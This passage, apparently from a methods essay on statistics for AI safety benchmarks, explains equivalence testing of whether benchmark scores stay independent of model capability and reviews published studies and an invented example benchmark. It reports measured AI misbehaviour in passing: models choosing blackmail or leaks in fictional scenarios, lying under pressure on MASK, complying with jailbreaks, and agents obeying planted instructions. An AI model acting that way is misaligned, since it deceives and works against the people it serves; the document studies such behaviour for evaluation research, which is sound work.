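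The number of developers matters even more. If there are K developers and n models in all, the variance is roughly

a·b/K + (1 − a·b)/n.

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With a × b at 0.24 and a margin of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0 cannot pass with fewer than seven developers, however many models each one releases. Reaching 80% power takes at least 22 developers. The approximation is crude with few developers, and the real requirement is probably higher. It also assumes that the claim is about developers in general and that the tested developers are a sample of them. A claim about only four named developers could rest on data from those four, but it would not apply to any others.

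### How long the wait would be

The 20 models that met the eligibility rules of Thomas and colleagues, described in the previous section, came out over 293 days, or one every 15.4 days. At that rate, 32 models would take about 16 months, 93 would take nearly four years, and the 158 in the example with four models per developer would take more than six and a half years.

Even these waits may be too short under those rules. Of the 20 models, six each came from OpenAI and Anthropic and four each from Google and xAI. With the similarities assumed above, 93 models from the same four developers would carry about as much information as 17 independent models, so the test could not pass at a margin of 0.3 even after the builder had waited four years.

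The first and last models in a cohort that spans four years may differ so much in training that a single correlation describes neither. The benchmark may also have hit its ceiling by the end of that span, as three of Zhu's ten anchor benchmarks did within the period he studied.

### Getting a verdict sooner

The simplest remedy is to widen the margin. With a margin of 0.5, 32 independent models give 80% power, so a builder could finish the test in 16 months instead of nearly four years. But a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.45 would then count as independent of capability, although Ren and colleagues called correlations low only below 0.40.

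Including more developers, open-weight models and model sizes shortens the wait for enough models without weakening the claim. Desai and colleagues assembled 53 models from 31 families, with open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. With an average of 1.7 models per family and the similarities assumed earlier, such a cohort would be equivalent to about 46 independent models, or somewhat fewer because the families differ in size. That is close to the 51 needed for a margin of 0.4. However, small open models may behave differently from the commercial systems most people use. Finding no trend across the whole cohort could hide one among the strongest models, so the builder should also register a separate analysis of those, even though it will have little statistical power.

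A builder can also put the margin on the slope instead of the correlation. This makes sense when the later cohort covers a different range of capability from the construction panel, since the same slope then produces a different correlation. Lakens describes the same issue in psychology: a standardised margin can give different verdicts on the same raw difference, because the spread of scores differs between studies. The standard error of a slope is

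scatter around the line / (spread of capability × √n).

Suppose safety scores have a scatter of 10 points around the line, and the margin is 3 points per unit of capability. If capability has a standard deviation of 1 unit in the cohort, the test needs about 95 models for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 2 units, it needs about 24. This reduction is valid only if the relation is linear. Adding very weak models is an easy way to widen the range, but if the relation is curved, they mostly help to measure the slope at capability levels of no interest.

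A builder worried only about safetywashing can also use fewer models by testing just the upper limit on the correlation with capability. At a margin of 0.3, this takes 68 models instead of 93. The builder can then say that the benchmark does not reward capability, but not that its scores are unrelated to capability, because they could still fall as capability rises.

Bayesian updating gives a probability instead of a pass or fail. A reader states how plausible each possible correlation was before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results from the later models. For example, a reader whose prior on Fisher's scale is a normal curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, starts with a 70% probability that the correlation is within ±0.3. If 21 independent models show a correlation of 0, that probability rises to 91%. For a more sceptical reader, whose curve has the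 same width but is centred on a correlation of 0.5, the same result raises the probability from 21% to 70%.

Both readers learn something from a cohort too small to pass the equivalence test, but they still disagree. Neither should centre the starting curve on the construction panel's result without allowing for the bias from using that panel to choose the items. Lakens points out that Bayesian and conventional tests answer complementary questions, and that researchers can report both.

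Resampling by developer gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it does not reduce the number of models needed. This version of the bootstrap draws all of a developer's models together, so similar models are included or left out as a group. Desai and colleagues drew whole model families, while Wang and colleagues drew whole developers. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the lower end of the interval moved from 0.07 to 0.00 when they resampled developers instead of single models. But this method is also unreliable when there are few developers. Four developers allow only 35 distinct draws, and some of those consist of one developer repeated four times.

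The trend within developers needs a separate calculation. Wang and colleagues correlated capability with avoidance of blackmail or leaks for each developer, and the results ranged from −1.00 for Mistral to 0.71 for Anthropic. But Mistral contributed only four models, and if safety scores were unrelated to capability, four models would still fall into perfectly reversed order by chance once in 24 times. A better method is to subtract each developer's average from its models' capability and safety scores, then compute one correlation across all the remainders. Estimating each developer's average uses up roughly one model's worth of information, so 60 models from 20 developers provide about as much as 41 independent models. That is enough for an observed correlation of 0 to pass at a margin of 0.3.

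### Testing whether the correlation has changed

A builder may also want to know whether a benchmark has become less flat than it was. It is not enough to find that the correlation was non-significant in the old panel and is significant in the later cohort. Suppose that 30 older models have a correlation of 0.05 and 30 later ones have a correlation of 0.45. Only the second is significant. To test the change itself, the analyst subtracts one from the other on Fisher's scale and divides by the standard error of the difference:

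(z₂ − z₁) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)).

Here the ratio is 0.435/0.272, or 1.6, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A change in correlation is harder to establish than a single correlation because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detection, a correlation of 0.3 in one cohort requires 85 models, while a rise from 0 to 0.3 between cohorts requires 167 in each.

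The formula requires two sets of models with no overlap. If the new panel contains the old one, the two correlations share data, and the analyst has to resample while preserving that overlap. Wang and colleagues did this when they expanded a panel from 21 models to 40. The correlation between capability and avoidance of blackmail or leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, but the interval for the change ran from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero.

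If a change is detected, the models may have changed, or the old correlation may have been too close to zero because the builder chose items to make it so. To tell which, the builder can run the frozen benchmark on older models that were not in the construction panel. If these also show a correlation, the choice of items is the likelier cause. If only the later models show one, something about the models has changed. This comparison does not affect the verdict on the registered claim, which concerns only the later models.

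### Looking more than once

Breakwater's plan forbids computing the correlation before the closing date, because each extra test is another chance for error. If the true correlation is 0 and the analyst tests for significance at the 5% level five times, once after each fifth of the cohort, the chance of finding a significant correlation at least once is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

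Testing more than once also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a benchmark's true correlation with capability is exactly 0.3, the margin, and the plan is to test 93 models. A single test at the end would pass the benchmark 5% of the time. If the analyst also tests after 48 models and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to almost 8%. Extending the closing date after a disappointing result counts as another test, even if the plan was to test only once.

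A builder who wants an early answer can plan two tests, one halfway through and one on the full cohort, and split the permitted error between them in advance. Using a 95% interval for each test instead of a 90% one keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% or below. The full cohort must then be 113 models instead of 93, but a benchmark with a true correlation of 0 has about a one in four chance of passing at the halfway point, with 57 models.

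Another approach is to stop adding models once the interval around the correlation is narrow enough, whatever the correlation is. *Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients* proposes this rule for studies in general. The rule leaves an analyst little room to stop on a lucky value, because the interval's width depends mainly on the number of models. Whoever calculates the width also sees the correlation, so someone other than the benchmark's builder should do it.

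### Four verdicts

The test can end in one of four ways. The examples use a margin of 0.3.

| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The scores are spread out enough, and the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin | 93 models, correlation 0.08, interval −0.09 to 0.25 |
| Refuted | The scores are spread out enough, and the 90% interval lies wholly outside the margin | 40 models, correlation 0.60, interval 0.40 to 0.75 |
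| Undecided | The scores are spread out enough, but the interval crosses the margin, or the cohort is smaller than the registered minimum | 40 models, correlation 0.20, interval −0.07 to 0.44 |
| Untestable | Safety or capability scores have bunched so closely that measurement error could hide a trend | Nearly every model scores between 98% and 100% |

Under these rules, the verdict depends mainly on whether the interval stays below 0.3, rather than on whether the correlation differs significantly from 0. With 40 models and a correlation of 0.35, the 90% interval is 0.09 to 0.56. The correlation is significant, but the interval includes values on both sides of 0.3, so the verdict is undecided. With 400 independent models, a correlation of 0.12 is also significant, but the benchmark is confirmed as flat because the whole interval is below 0.3.

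Refuting the claim also takes strong evidence. With 32 models, the observed correlation has to exceed about 0.55, or 0.56 with the correction for ranks. A small cohort will therefore usually leave the claim undecided, whether it is true or false. Builders may be tempted to report an undecided result as "no evidence against flatness", which would repeat the mistake that equivalence testing is meant to prevent.

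The check for bunched scores has to come first, because bunching could let a useless test pass. A builder can set that check's threshold from the measurement error. If 90% of the variance in each score reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.33 would be measured as about 0.30, which is a tolerable loss.

For Breakwater, with 600 independent items and an average score of 95%, the random error in one model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. For 90% of the variance in scores across the cohort to reflect real differences between models, the observed standard deviation has to be at least 2.8 points, or 5.2 points if the average score is 80%. Wide panels can meet this standard easily. On each of five tests in Wang and colleagues' expanded panel, the largest error for any model was between 13% and 25% of the standard deviation between models. At least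 94% of the variance was therefore real, if the only error counted is from sampling items and answers.

Tied scores also make the interval formulas less accurate. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* studied variables that can take only a few values. In its examples, the approximation built into a common software package gave variances that differed considerably from the bootstrap's, while a formula derived for such data agreed with the bootstrap. If many models share a score but the cohort still passes the spread check, the analyst should bootstrap the interval instead of using 1/√(n − 3).

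Waiting for more models can resolve an undecided verdict, but it won't make an untestable benchmark testable if the new models keep scoring near the top. That benchmark needs harder items, and new items require a new registration.

### Choosing a margin by its use

Lakens recommends setting margins from theory or a cost-benefit analysis. Where neither is available, he suggests using the smallest effect that researchers can reliably test with their resources. This fallback suits a psychologist deciding whether an effect is worth studying, but it suits benchmark builders less well because it allows them a wider margin when they collect fewer models. The margin should depend on how the score will be used, and the number of available models should determine only whether a test is possible.

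For people who use a leaderboard to see which models are safer, a correlation can be expressed as the chance that the more capable of two randomly chosen models has the higher safety score. If safety and capability are roughly normally distributed, that chance is 50% at a rank correlation of 0, about 60% at 0.3, 64% at 0.4 and 67% at 0.5. The builder can ask users for the highest chance they would accept, then register the matching correlation.

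A benchmark used to track progress needs a margin on the slope. In the first section's example, a new model gained 9 points of safety and 3 units of capability on its predecessor. If a regulator wants to be sure that capability accounts for no more than a third of the safety gain, capability may contribute at most 3 points over 3 units, so the margin is 1 point per unit. With a scatter of 10 points and a capability spread of 2 units, as in the earlier example, 80% power would require about 215 independent models, which is more than any builder could collect before the benchmark went out of date.

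A company choosing between two models that differ by half a unit of capability can tolerate a much steeper slope. A slope of 3 points per unit would shift the comparison by only 1.5 points, and a test with a margin of 3 points per unit takes about 24 models. The same cohort could therefore confirm that a benchmark is flat enough for choosing between similar models without settling whether it is flat enough for measuring progress between generations. A maintainer who reports that a benchmark is flat should give the margin in the same sentence, as Lakens advises for paper abstracts.

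Breakwater's builder might reasonably choose a margin of 0.40 for ranking models, with at least 60 models from at least 20 developers. The original cap of three models per family would have to apply per developer instead, since a developer that released four families in a year could otherwise contribute twelve models. If the spread of sizes keeps the capability correlation within developers to 0.1, the cohort is equivalent to about 54 independent models, slightly more than the 51 needed for 80% power. If that correlation is 0.4, power falls to about 67%, and a truly flat benchmark has a one in three chance of an undecided result.

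## What tests on newer models have found

Of the studies discussed so far, the audit by Wang and colleagues comes closest to the test planned for Breakwater. They measured how two safety scores correlated with capability on one set of models, wrote down a prediction about one of the correlations, and measured again after adding newer models. But they set no flatness margin and registered nothing with an outside party. None of the other studies of newer models below registered a flatness test either. The results of all these studies therefore can't confirm or refute a flatness claim under the previous section's rules, but they show how far capability correlations have moved as new models arrived.

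### A panel that grew from 21 models to 41

Wang and colleagues started with 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. Their capability score averages each model's standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They ran both tests themselves under a single protocol. They excluded DeepSeek-R1 because its GPQA results were unstable, which left 21 models. The capability score is narrow, but its correlation of 0.60 with success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks suggests that it isn't just noise.

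The first safety measure tests for misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the interests of the people it works for. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and its score is the share of decisions in which it did neither. Mistral Large scored 15% and o3-mini scored 99%. The second measure is jailbreak resistance. Each model received 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreak formats, and a language model graded how far the answers complied. Higher scores are safer on both measures.

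On the first panel, misalignment safety correlated with capability at −0.44, so more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more often. Jailbreak resistance correlated with capability at 0.08.

Wang and colleagues report that in July 2026 they added newer models in two steps. They picked eight candidates for the first step and, after seeing the first results, 17 more for the second. Technical failures removed five of the 25 from the jailbreak measure and six from the misalignment measure.

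| Models | Number | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| Added in the first step | 6 | 0.54 | |
| Added in the second step | 13 | 0.01 | |
| All models together | 40 (41 for jailbreaks) | −0.16 | 0.34 |

The correlations for the added models alone are weak evidence. If safety and capability were unrelated, a set of six models would show a correlation of 0.54 or stronger, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. For the 13 models in the second step, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.54 to 0.56, which includes the original −0.44.

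The original correlation was uncertain too, with a bootstrap interval from −0.85 to 0.09, so there may have been no trend in the first place. Across all 19 added models, the correlation was 0.07. Comparing that with the original panel by the formula in the previous section gives a ratio of 1.6, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' own interval for the change, which includes zero.

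If the correlation did weaken, a different mix of developers is probably not the reason. Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the expanded panel, with the same number per developer as in the original panel, and the median correlation was −0.17. The data are consistent with either a real difference between generations or chance. The two panels also don't separate the generations cleanly. The paper calls the additions a 2026 expansion, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

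### A prediction that half held

Before the second step, Wang and colleagues predicted that the pooled misalignment correlation would be between −0.20 and 0.25, and that its 95% interval would exclude −0.44. They also wrote that the prediction would fail if the correlation was −0.35 or lower and statistically significant.

The pooled correlation was −0.16, within the predicted range. The prediction also required the interval to exclude −0.44, but it ran from −0.54 to 0.22. The result therefore met only part of the prediction. It did not meet the condition for outright failure either, so the notes contained no verdict for it.

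The two parts could conflict. The interval extended 0.38 below the estimate, so an interval of that width could have excluded −0.44 only if the estimate was above about −0.06. Any result in the lowest third of the predicted range would have satisfied the first part and failed the second. A builder can find such a conflict before registration by simulating a few results and applying the verdict rule to each.

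The successful part of the prediction is useful but modest evidence. Wang and colleagues had already seen the results for 27 of the models in the pooled panel. Averaging the three groups' correlations, weighted by the number of models, gives −0.15, close to the actual pooled figure. By this rough method, the pooled correlation would fall in the predicted range whenever the 13 new models had a correlation above about −0.13. This would happen about two-thirds of the time if their true correlation was 0, and about one time in seven if it was still −0.44. The success therefore favours a true correlation of 0 over one of −0.44 by between four and five to one.

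Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory and don't claim that any were preregistered. They entered the dates on their notes themselves, and the dates in their data files don't record when they collected the data. They planned each step after seeing the results of the previous one, and the pooled panel includes the observations that prompted the follow-up.

A public registry would have solved the dating problem with almost no effort. The other problems would still affect the pooled figure, but not the result for the 13 models of the second step, because Wang and colleagues wrote the prediction before collecting those models' results. The correlation for those 13 models, 0.01, is the figure in the study least affected by these problems. With so few models, though, its 90% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.49, which is too wide to show independence even with a margin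 of 0.40.

### The correlation that started near zero

Of the results in these studies, the one for jailbreak resistance comes closest to testing a claim that a benchmark is independent of capability. The measure's correlation with capability was 0.08 on 21 models and 0.34 on the expanded panel. Wang and colleagues did not claim independence, but a benchmark builder could easily have done so from the first result.

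An equivalence test would not quite have supported the claim. With 21 independent models, a correlation of 0.08 has a 90% interval from about −0.30 to 0.44, which extends past the margin of 0.40, so the result is undecided. With 26 models and the same correlation, the benchmark would have passed. The result for all 41 models is also undecided, because its 90% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.55.

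The estimated change of 0.26 has a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.69, so the data don't establish that the relation between capability and jailbreak resistance changed. With so few models, only a large change was likely to be detected. If the original 21 models and the 20 added ones were two separate cohorts, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a correlation of 0 only if the new correlation was about 0.74 or higher.

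Pooling older and newer models can also produce a correlation that neither group has on its own. Suppose three older models have capabilities 1, 2 and 3 and all score 60 for jailbreak resistance, while three newer ones have capabilities 4, 5 and 6 and all score 80. The rank correlation across all six is 0.88. If developers improved their safety training between the two generations, the paper's pooled correlation would rise in the same way. The paper doesn't report a separate jailbreak correlation for the 20 added models, so readers can't distinguish this effect from a trend among the newer models themselves. Breakwater's plan avoids the problem by computing its main correlation on later models only.

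### Trends within developers

Six developers contributed at least four models each to the expanded panel. The table gives the capability correlation within each developer's models.

| Developer | Jailbreak resistance | Misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
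| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

There are too few models here to conclude that some developers' models get safer as they get stronger while others' get less safe. With five models and no real relation, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction occurs about 8% of the time, and the table has twelve correlations. The Anthropic figure for jailbreaks is also based on ranking models that nearly all score close to the maximum.

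The results do not support the idea that safety changes with capability at the same rate for all developers. Qwen's models even show opposite trends on the two safety measures. Models of similar capability can also differ widely in safety. At a capability score of about 0.8, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

### Early correlations that shrank

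Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm was −0.64 on seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 on 18. Both are safety benchmarks, so this correlation doesn't measure either one's relationship with capability. All 18 models belonged to the original panel, so the change reflects which models the team had run, not the release of newer models. The figure for 18 models is also fragile, since leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to 0.39.

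In a second case, R-Judge specificity correlated with misalignment safety at 0.41 across 18 models, after adjustment for capability. Before adding more models, Wang and colleagues decided not to pursue the result if the correlation fell below 0.30. It fell to 0.23 across 25 models, and they ran no further models on R-Judge.

These correlations were large when the researchers first noticed them and later shrank, while the jailbreak correlation started close to zero and grew. Sampling error alone tends to produce both patterns, because an unusually large correlation was probably inflated by chance, and one near zero has almost no room to get smaller. If a builder declares a benchmark independent of capability after seeing a correlation near zero, the next measurement will probably be further from zero, even if the models haven't changed.

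### Results that went missing

Wang and colleagues also excluded some newer models. Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models either returned usable answers to fewer than half of the capability questions or reasoned without stopping. MiniMax-M3 ran out of space before finishing many of its answers in the misalignment scenarios. The exclusion rules rightly did not depend on how safe the answers were, but they still removed a fifth or more of the candidates, and the excluded models may not be a random sample. A builder who needs 60 models for a verdict should therefore start with more than 60.

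The treatment of unreadable answers also mattered on the older models. InjecAgent tests whether an AI agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. The share of usable outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated with capability at 0.55. Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 32% among usable outputs, but would score 12% if every unusable output counted as unsafe and 74% if every one counted as safe. The choice matters much less for o3-mini, whose outputs were all usable. This is the same effect as in the invented example of the weak and strong model.

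### One panel split by release date

Desai and colleagues had more models but a less direct test. They split their 53 models at October 2024, a date chosen to make the two groups roughly equal, and repeated their main analyses on the 27 older and 26 newer models. They reduced each of nine findings to a single statistic and stated what value would mean the finding held.

| Finding | Older models | Newer models |
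|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks agree with one another more than safety benchmarks do | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Categories of capability benchmark are hard to tell apart | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks follow capability more than other safety categories | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones | −0.51 | −0.30 |
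| Benchmarks with the same scoring format agree more than benchmarks on the same subject | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Bias benchmarks group by design, not by the demographic group they concern | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning than to bias | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness test, is closer to knowledge than to bias | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| OR-Bench, a test of refusing harmless requests, is closer to its own category than to capability | −0.38 | −0.36 |

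Most of the statistics are differences between average correlations or, for scoring format, between regression coefficients. The figure for refusals is an average correlation, and it is negative because Desai and colleagues set the direction of every benchmark's scores so that higher is better.

Eight of the nine findings held in both halves. The exception was OR-Bench, whose statistic on all 53 models was −0.52, with an interval entirely below zero. In each half the statistic was still clearly negative, but the interval included zero. Desai and colleagues attribute this to the smaller samples, which is reasonable because halving the number of models makes an interval about 1.4 times as wide.

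This is good evidence that the broad pattern of agreement between benchmarks does not come only from old, weak models, but it is not evidence that any safety benchmark stayed independent of capability. The findings about capability are mostly that safety benchmarks depend on it, so when they hold on newer models, the dependence has persisted. The OR-Bench finding comes closest to showing independence, but it is only that OR-Bench agrees more with similar benchmarks than with capability benchmarks. That could be true even if its correlation with capability were well outside a margin of 0.40.

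Several of the statistics also use absolute correlations, which ignore the sign. If a benchmark had a correlation of 0.4 with capability among older models and −0.4 among newer ones, it would contribute the same amount to the third row of the table in both halves, even though the trend on a leaderboard would have reversed.

The split was also retrospective. Desai and colleagues suspected DecodingTrust-Fair because of its correlations across all 53 models, so they had already used both halves to form the hypothesis that the split then appeared to confirm. The evidence for the BBQ finding is stronger because the finding came from an earlier analysis of a different set of results, published in 2023, in which BBQ accuracy grouped with reasoning. Desai and colleagues then found the same on models released from October 2024 onwards. A claim based on early models therefore held on later ones, although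 the claim was that the benchmark depends on capability.

Their data also suggest how later models can change a benchmark's correlation with capability. WMDP counts a wrong answer as safe, and they treated refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. A knowledgeable model that refuses can therefore score the same as one that lacks the knowledge. If more strong models refuse, the strong negative correlation of 2024 will weaken even though the models' knowledge keeps growing.

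### MASK and the claim that honesty does not rise with scale

Some benchmark builders published claims that their benchmarks were independent of capability, then published scores for models released later. Comparing those scores with the claims provides a different kind of evidence, but the check is informal because nobody chose the later models or the analysis in advance.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. For each of 1,500 examples, they ask a model a factual question in neutral terms to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation that rewards saying something else. The model counts as lying if its statement contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. The honesty score is the percentage of examples on which the model doesn't lie.

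In *The MASK Benchmark*, honesty had a rank correlation of −0.60 with training compute across 27 models from five families, while accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.80 to −0.28 for the honesty correlation. The Alignment Forum post announcing the paper says that "Honesty does not correlate with general capability," which doesn't fit these results. A footnote to the post makes the narrower claim that honesty does not improve with scale, and says that other versions of the score gave somewhat weaker negative correlations. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better than the claim of no correlation.

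Part of the negative trend may come from the scoring. A model can't count as lying about a question if it has no consistent belief about it, and Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a consistent belief. If the smaller one has a consistent belief in 60% of cases, it lies in 30% and scores 70%. If the larger one has a consistent belief in 90%, it lies in 45% and scores 55%. Among later models that nearly always have consistent beliefs, this source of the trend would disappear, and the correlation could move towards zero or become positive.

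Scale Labs, which built the *MASK* benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, runs a leaderboard with scores for later models on 500 private examples. The table pairs an earlier model from each of five developers with one released in or after March 2025, when the *MASK* paper appeared.

| Developer | Earlier model | Honesty score | Later model | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1 ± 1.3 | Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3 ± 2.3 |
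| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.7 ± 2.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9 ± 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) | 57.3 ± 2.6 | R1 (May 2025) | 53.0 ± 4.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4 ± 2.0 | Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large (November 2024) | 47.5 ± 1.7 | Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6 ± 3.3 |

Scores rise in two pairs and fall in three, though the DeepSeek and Mistral intervals overlap. Newer models show no sign of being more honest across the board, which agrees with the narrower claim. But one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, was far more honest on this test than the old trend would suggest. The developer again seems to matter more than the model's generation.

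The table doesn't test flatness, because it has no capability score, the pairs are a matter of judgement, and the reasoning settings differ. Reasoning can change scores a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 without extended thinking and 82.1 with it, whereas o3-mini's score fell slightly, from 49.7 at its lowest setting to 46.8 at its highest. Scale Labs also explains that contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Choosing prompts on which those models did badly would lower their scores relative to their successors', as with any construction panel.

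A blogger's rerun of MASK supports the same conclusion as the leaderboard. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of the project, covers seven newer models. Most were in line with the paper's negative trend or below it, but two were much more honest than the trend predicts and were also among the most accurate. The preview gives no scores or model names, and its training-computation figures for closed models are estimates. The project also uncovered an error in a public implementation of MASK that made it judge beliefs more strictly than the original. Scores from different versions of that code wouldn't be comparable, which is one reason to freeze the scorer.

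Two other uses of MASK provide little evidence about whether it stays independent of capability. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the honesty scores of 12 models that process images and text with how often they won a game by deceiving the other players. The correlation was −0.16, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45. Winning such a game is also not a measure of general capability. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported an index that averages MASK with five other tests of risky behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability and ninth on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and first on safety. These rankings show that the most capable model need not be the safest, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

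### HarmBench and the claim about model size

HarmBench measures how often a model attempts a harmful task when someone tries to get around its safeguards. *HarmBench* (2024) reported that "robustness is independent of model size" within a model family. Across six families, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, it found no correlation between a model's size and how well it resisted. Differences between families were large.

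The scoring partly explains this. A model fails if it clearly tries to do the harmful task, even if it does it badly, so a weak model doesn't pass just because it is incompetent. The exception was tasks that involve reproducing copyrighted text, where a model fails only if it produces an exact copy. The largest models failed these tasks more often, probably because smaller ones could not recall the text.

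This claim concerns models within the same family, so it is narrower than independence from capability across all models. The negative capability correlations that Ren, Basart and colleagues found for HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks do not contradict it, because a trend can exist across families without existing within any of them. The claim also depends on which families were tested. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that HarmBench covered a broad set of models without defining a representative way to sample them.

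The MLCommons benchmark has an explicit rule for selecting open models. It ranks them in two size classes by downloads over the past month and takes the most popular, with at most one per developer in each class. The rule selected ten models, but two dropped out when a hosting company changed its service. Eight models are far too few to test whether safety scores are independent of capability, but anyone could apply the same rule to later models.

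For newer models, the nearest evidence comes from other analyses. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak measure uses different requests and a different scorer, and its correlations within developers ranged from −0.40 to 0.80. Desai and colleagues ran HarmBench itself on their 53 models, including several from 2025 and at least one from 2026. They grouped it with other refusal benchmarks, and refusal is not among the safety categories they found to follow capability. Results often differ between benchmarks in that group, so the group's result is weak evidence about HarmBench alone. But they published the scores for every model and item, so anyone could measure HarmBench's correlation with capability before and after October 2024, and the trend within each family, without running new models.

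## How maintainers could publish flatness results over time

Few leaderboard readers will work out whether the scores follow capability, and any answer will go out of date as developers release more models. The benchmark's maintainers are better placed to publish the correlation between its scores and capability with every update, using the same rules each time.

Consistent records over time are rare even for safety benchmark scores. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist.

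### An example covering three half-years

Seawall is an invented benchmark with 600 items and a flatness margin of 0.40. On 15 December 2026, its maintainer froze version 1.0 of the items, the scorer and the capability score. Under the registered plan, the maintainer tests a new cohort every six months, with up to three models of different sizes from each developer. Each cohort needs at least 50 models from at least 20 developers. The published report opens with these details, a link to the registration and a list of every model, followed by one column of results for each group of models.

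| | Construction panel | January–June 2027 | July–December 2027 | January–June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 60 | 58 | 34 | 62 |
| Developers | 22 | 22 | 15 | 24 |
| Models excluded | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Capability correlation (90% interval) | 0.02 (−0.20 to 0.23) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.33) | 0.21 (−0.08 to 0.47) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.72) |
| Slope, in points per unit of capability | 0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) | 1.2 (−0.9 to 3.3) | 2.1 (−0.7 to 4.9) | 6.0 (4.3 to 7.7) |
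| Correlation within developers | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) | 0.10 (−0.18 to 0.36) | 0.25 (−0.14 to 0.57) | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.68) |
| Models within 5 points of the maximum | 3% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Score variance due to real differences | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Verdict | None | Confirmed | Undecided | Refuted |

The intervals treat models as independent, which is roughly right if each developer's models differ widely in size. A real report should resample whole developers and attach each developer's results and the reason for every exclusion.

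Among the 2028 models, one that is 2 units more capable than another typically scores 12 points higher on safety. Capability and safety have a correlation of 0.50 among models from the same developer, which suggests that the pattern isn't due only to safer developers moving ahead in capability.

In the second half of 2027, too few models qualified, and the interval crossed the margin. The maintainer published "undecided" on the planned date, because keeping the cohort open until the result was decisive would have meant an extra look at the data. If six-month cohorts regularly contain too few models, the maintainer can register year-long cohorts from then on.

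The capability score will eventually need a new version, because strong models will reach the ceiling of some of its benchmarks. When that happens, the maintainer should report the correlation for one cohort under both versions. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a jump in the correlation comes from the models or from the new score.

### Why each group needs its own column

A single cumulative correlation would have hidden the change in 2028. If all four groups have the same average scores and spread, the correlation across all 214 models is about 0.25, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 0.35. Seawall would therefore have passed in the same half-year that results from the 62 newest models refuted its claim. If every later cohort also had 62 models and a correlation of 0.60, the cumulative correlation would not refute the claim until six half-years later.

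Leaving out the construction panel helps because the maintainer chose the items to be flat on those models. Even then, the correlation across the 154 later models is 0.33, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.45, which leaves it undecided whether the benchmark is flat on them.

Pooling can also turn an undecided result into a pass. Adding the 34 models from late 2027 to the previous cohort gives a correlation of about 0.15, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.32. The interval is inside the margin, but 58 of the 92 models are from the previous cohort, for which the claim had already passed.

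Separate columns let a reader test whether the correlation has changed. Comparing early 2027 with early 2028 on Fisher's scale gives a ratio of 3.1, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. The ratio for the first two later cohorts is only 0.4, so the rise in correlation from 0.12 to 0.21 could easily be chance.

### When the test has to start again

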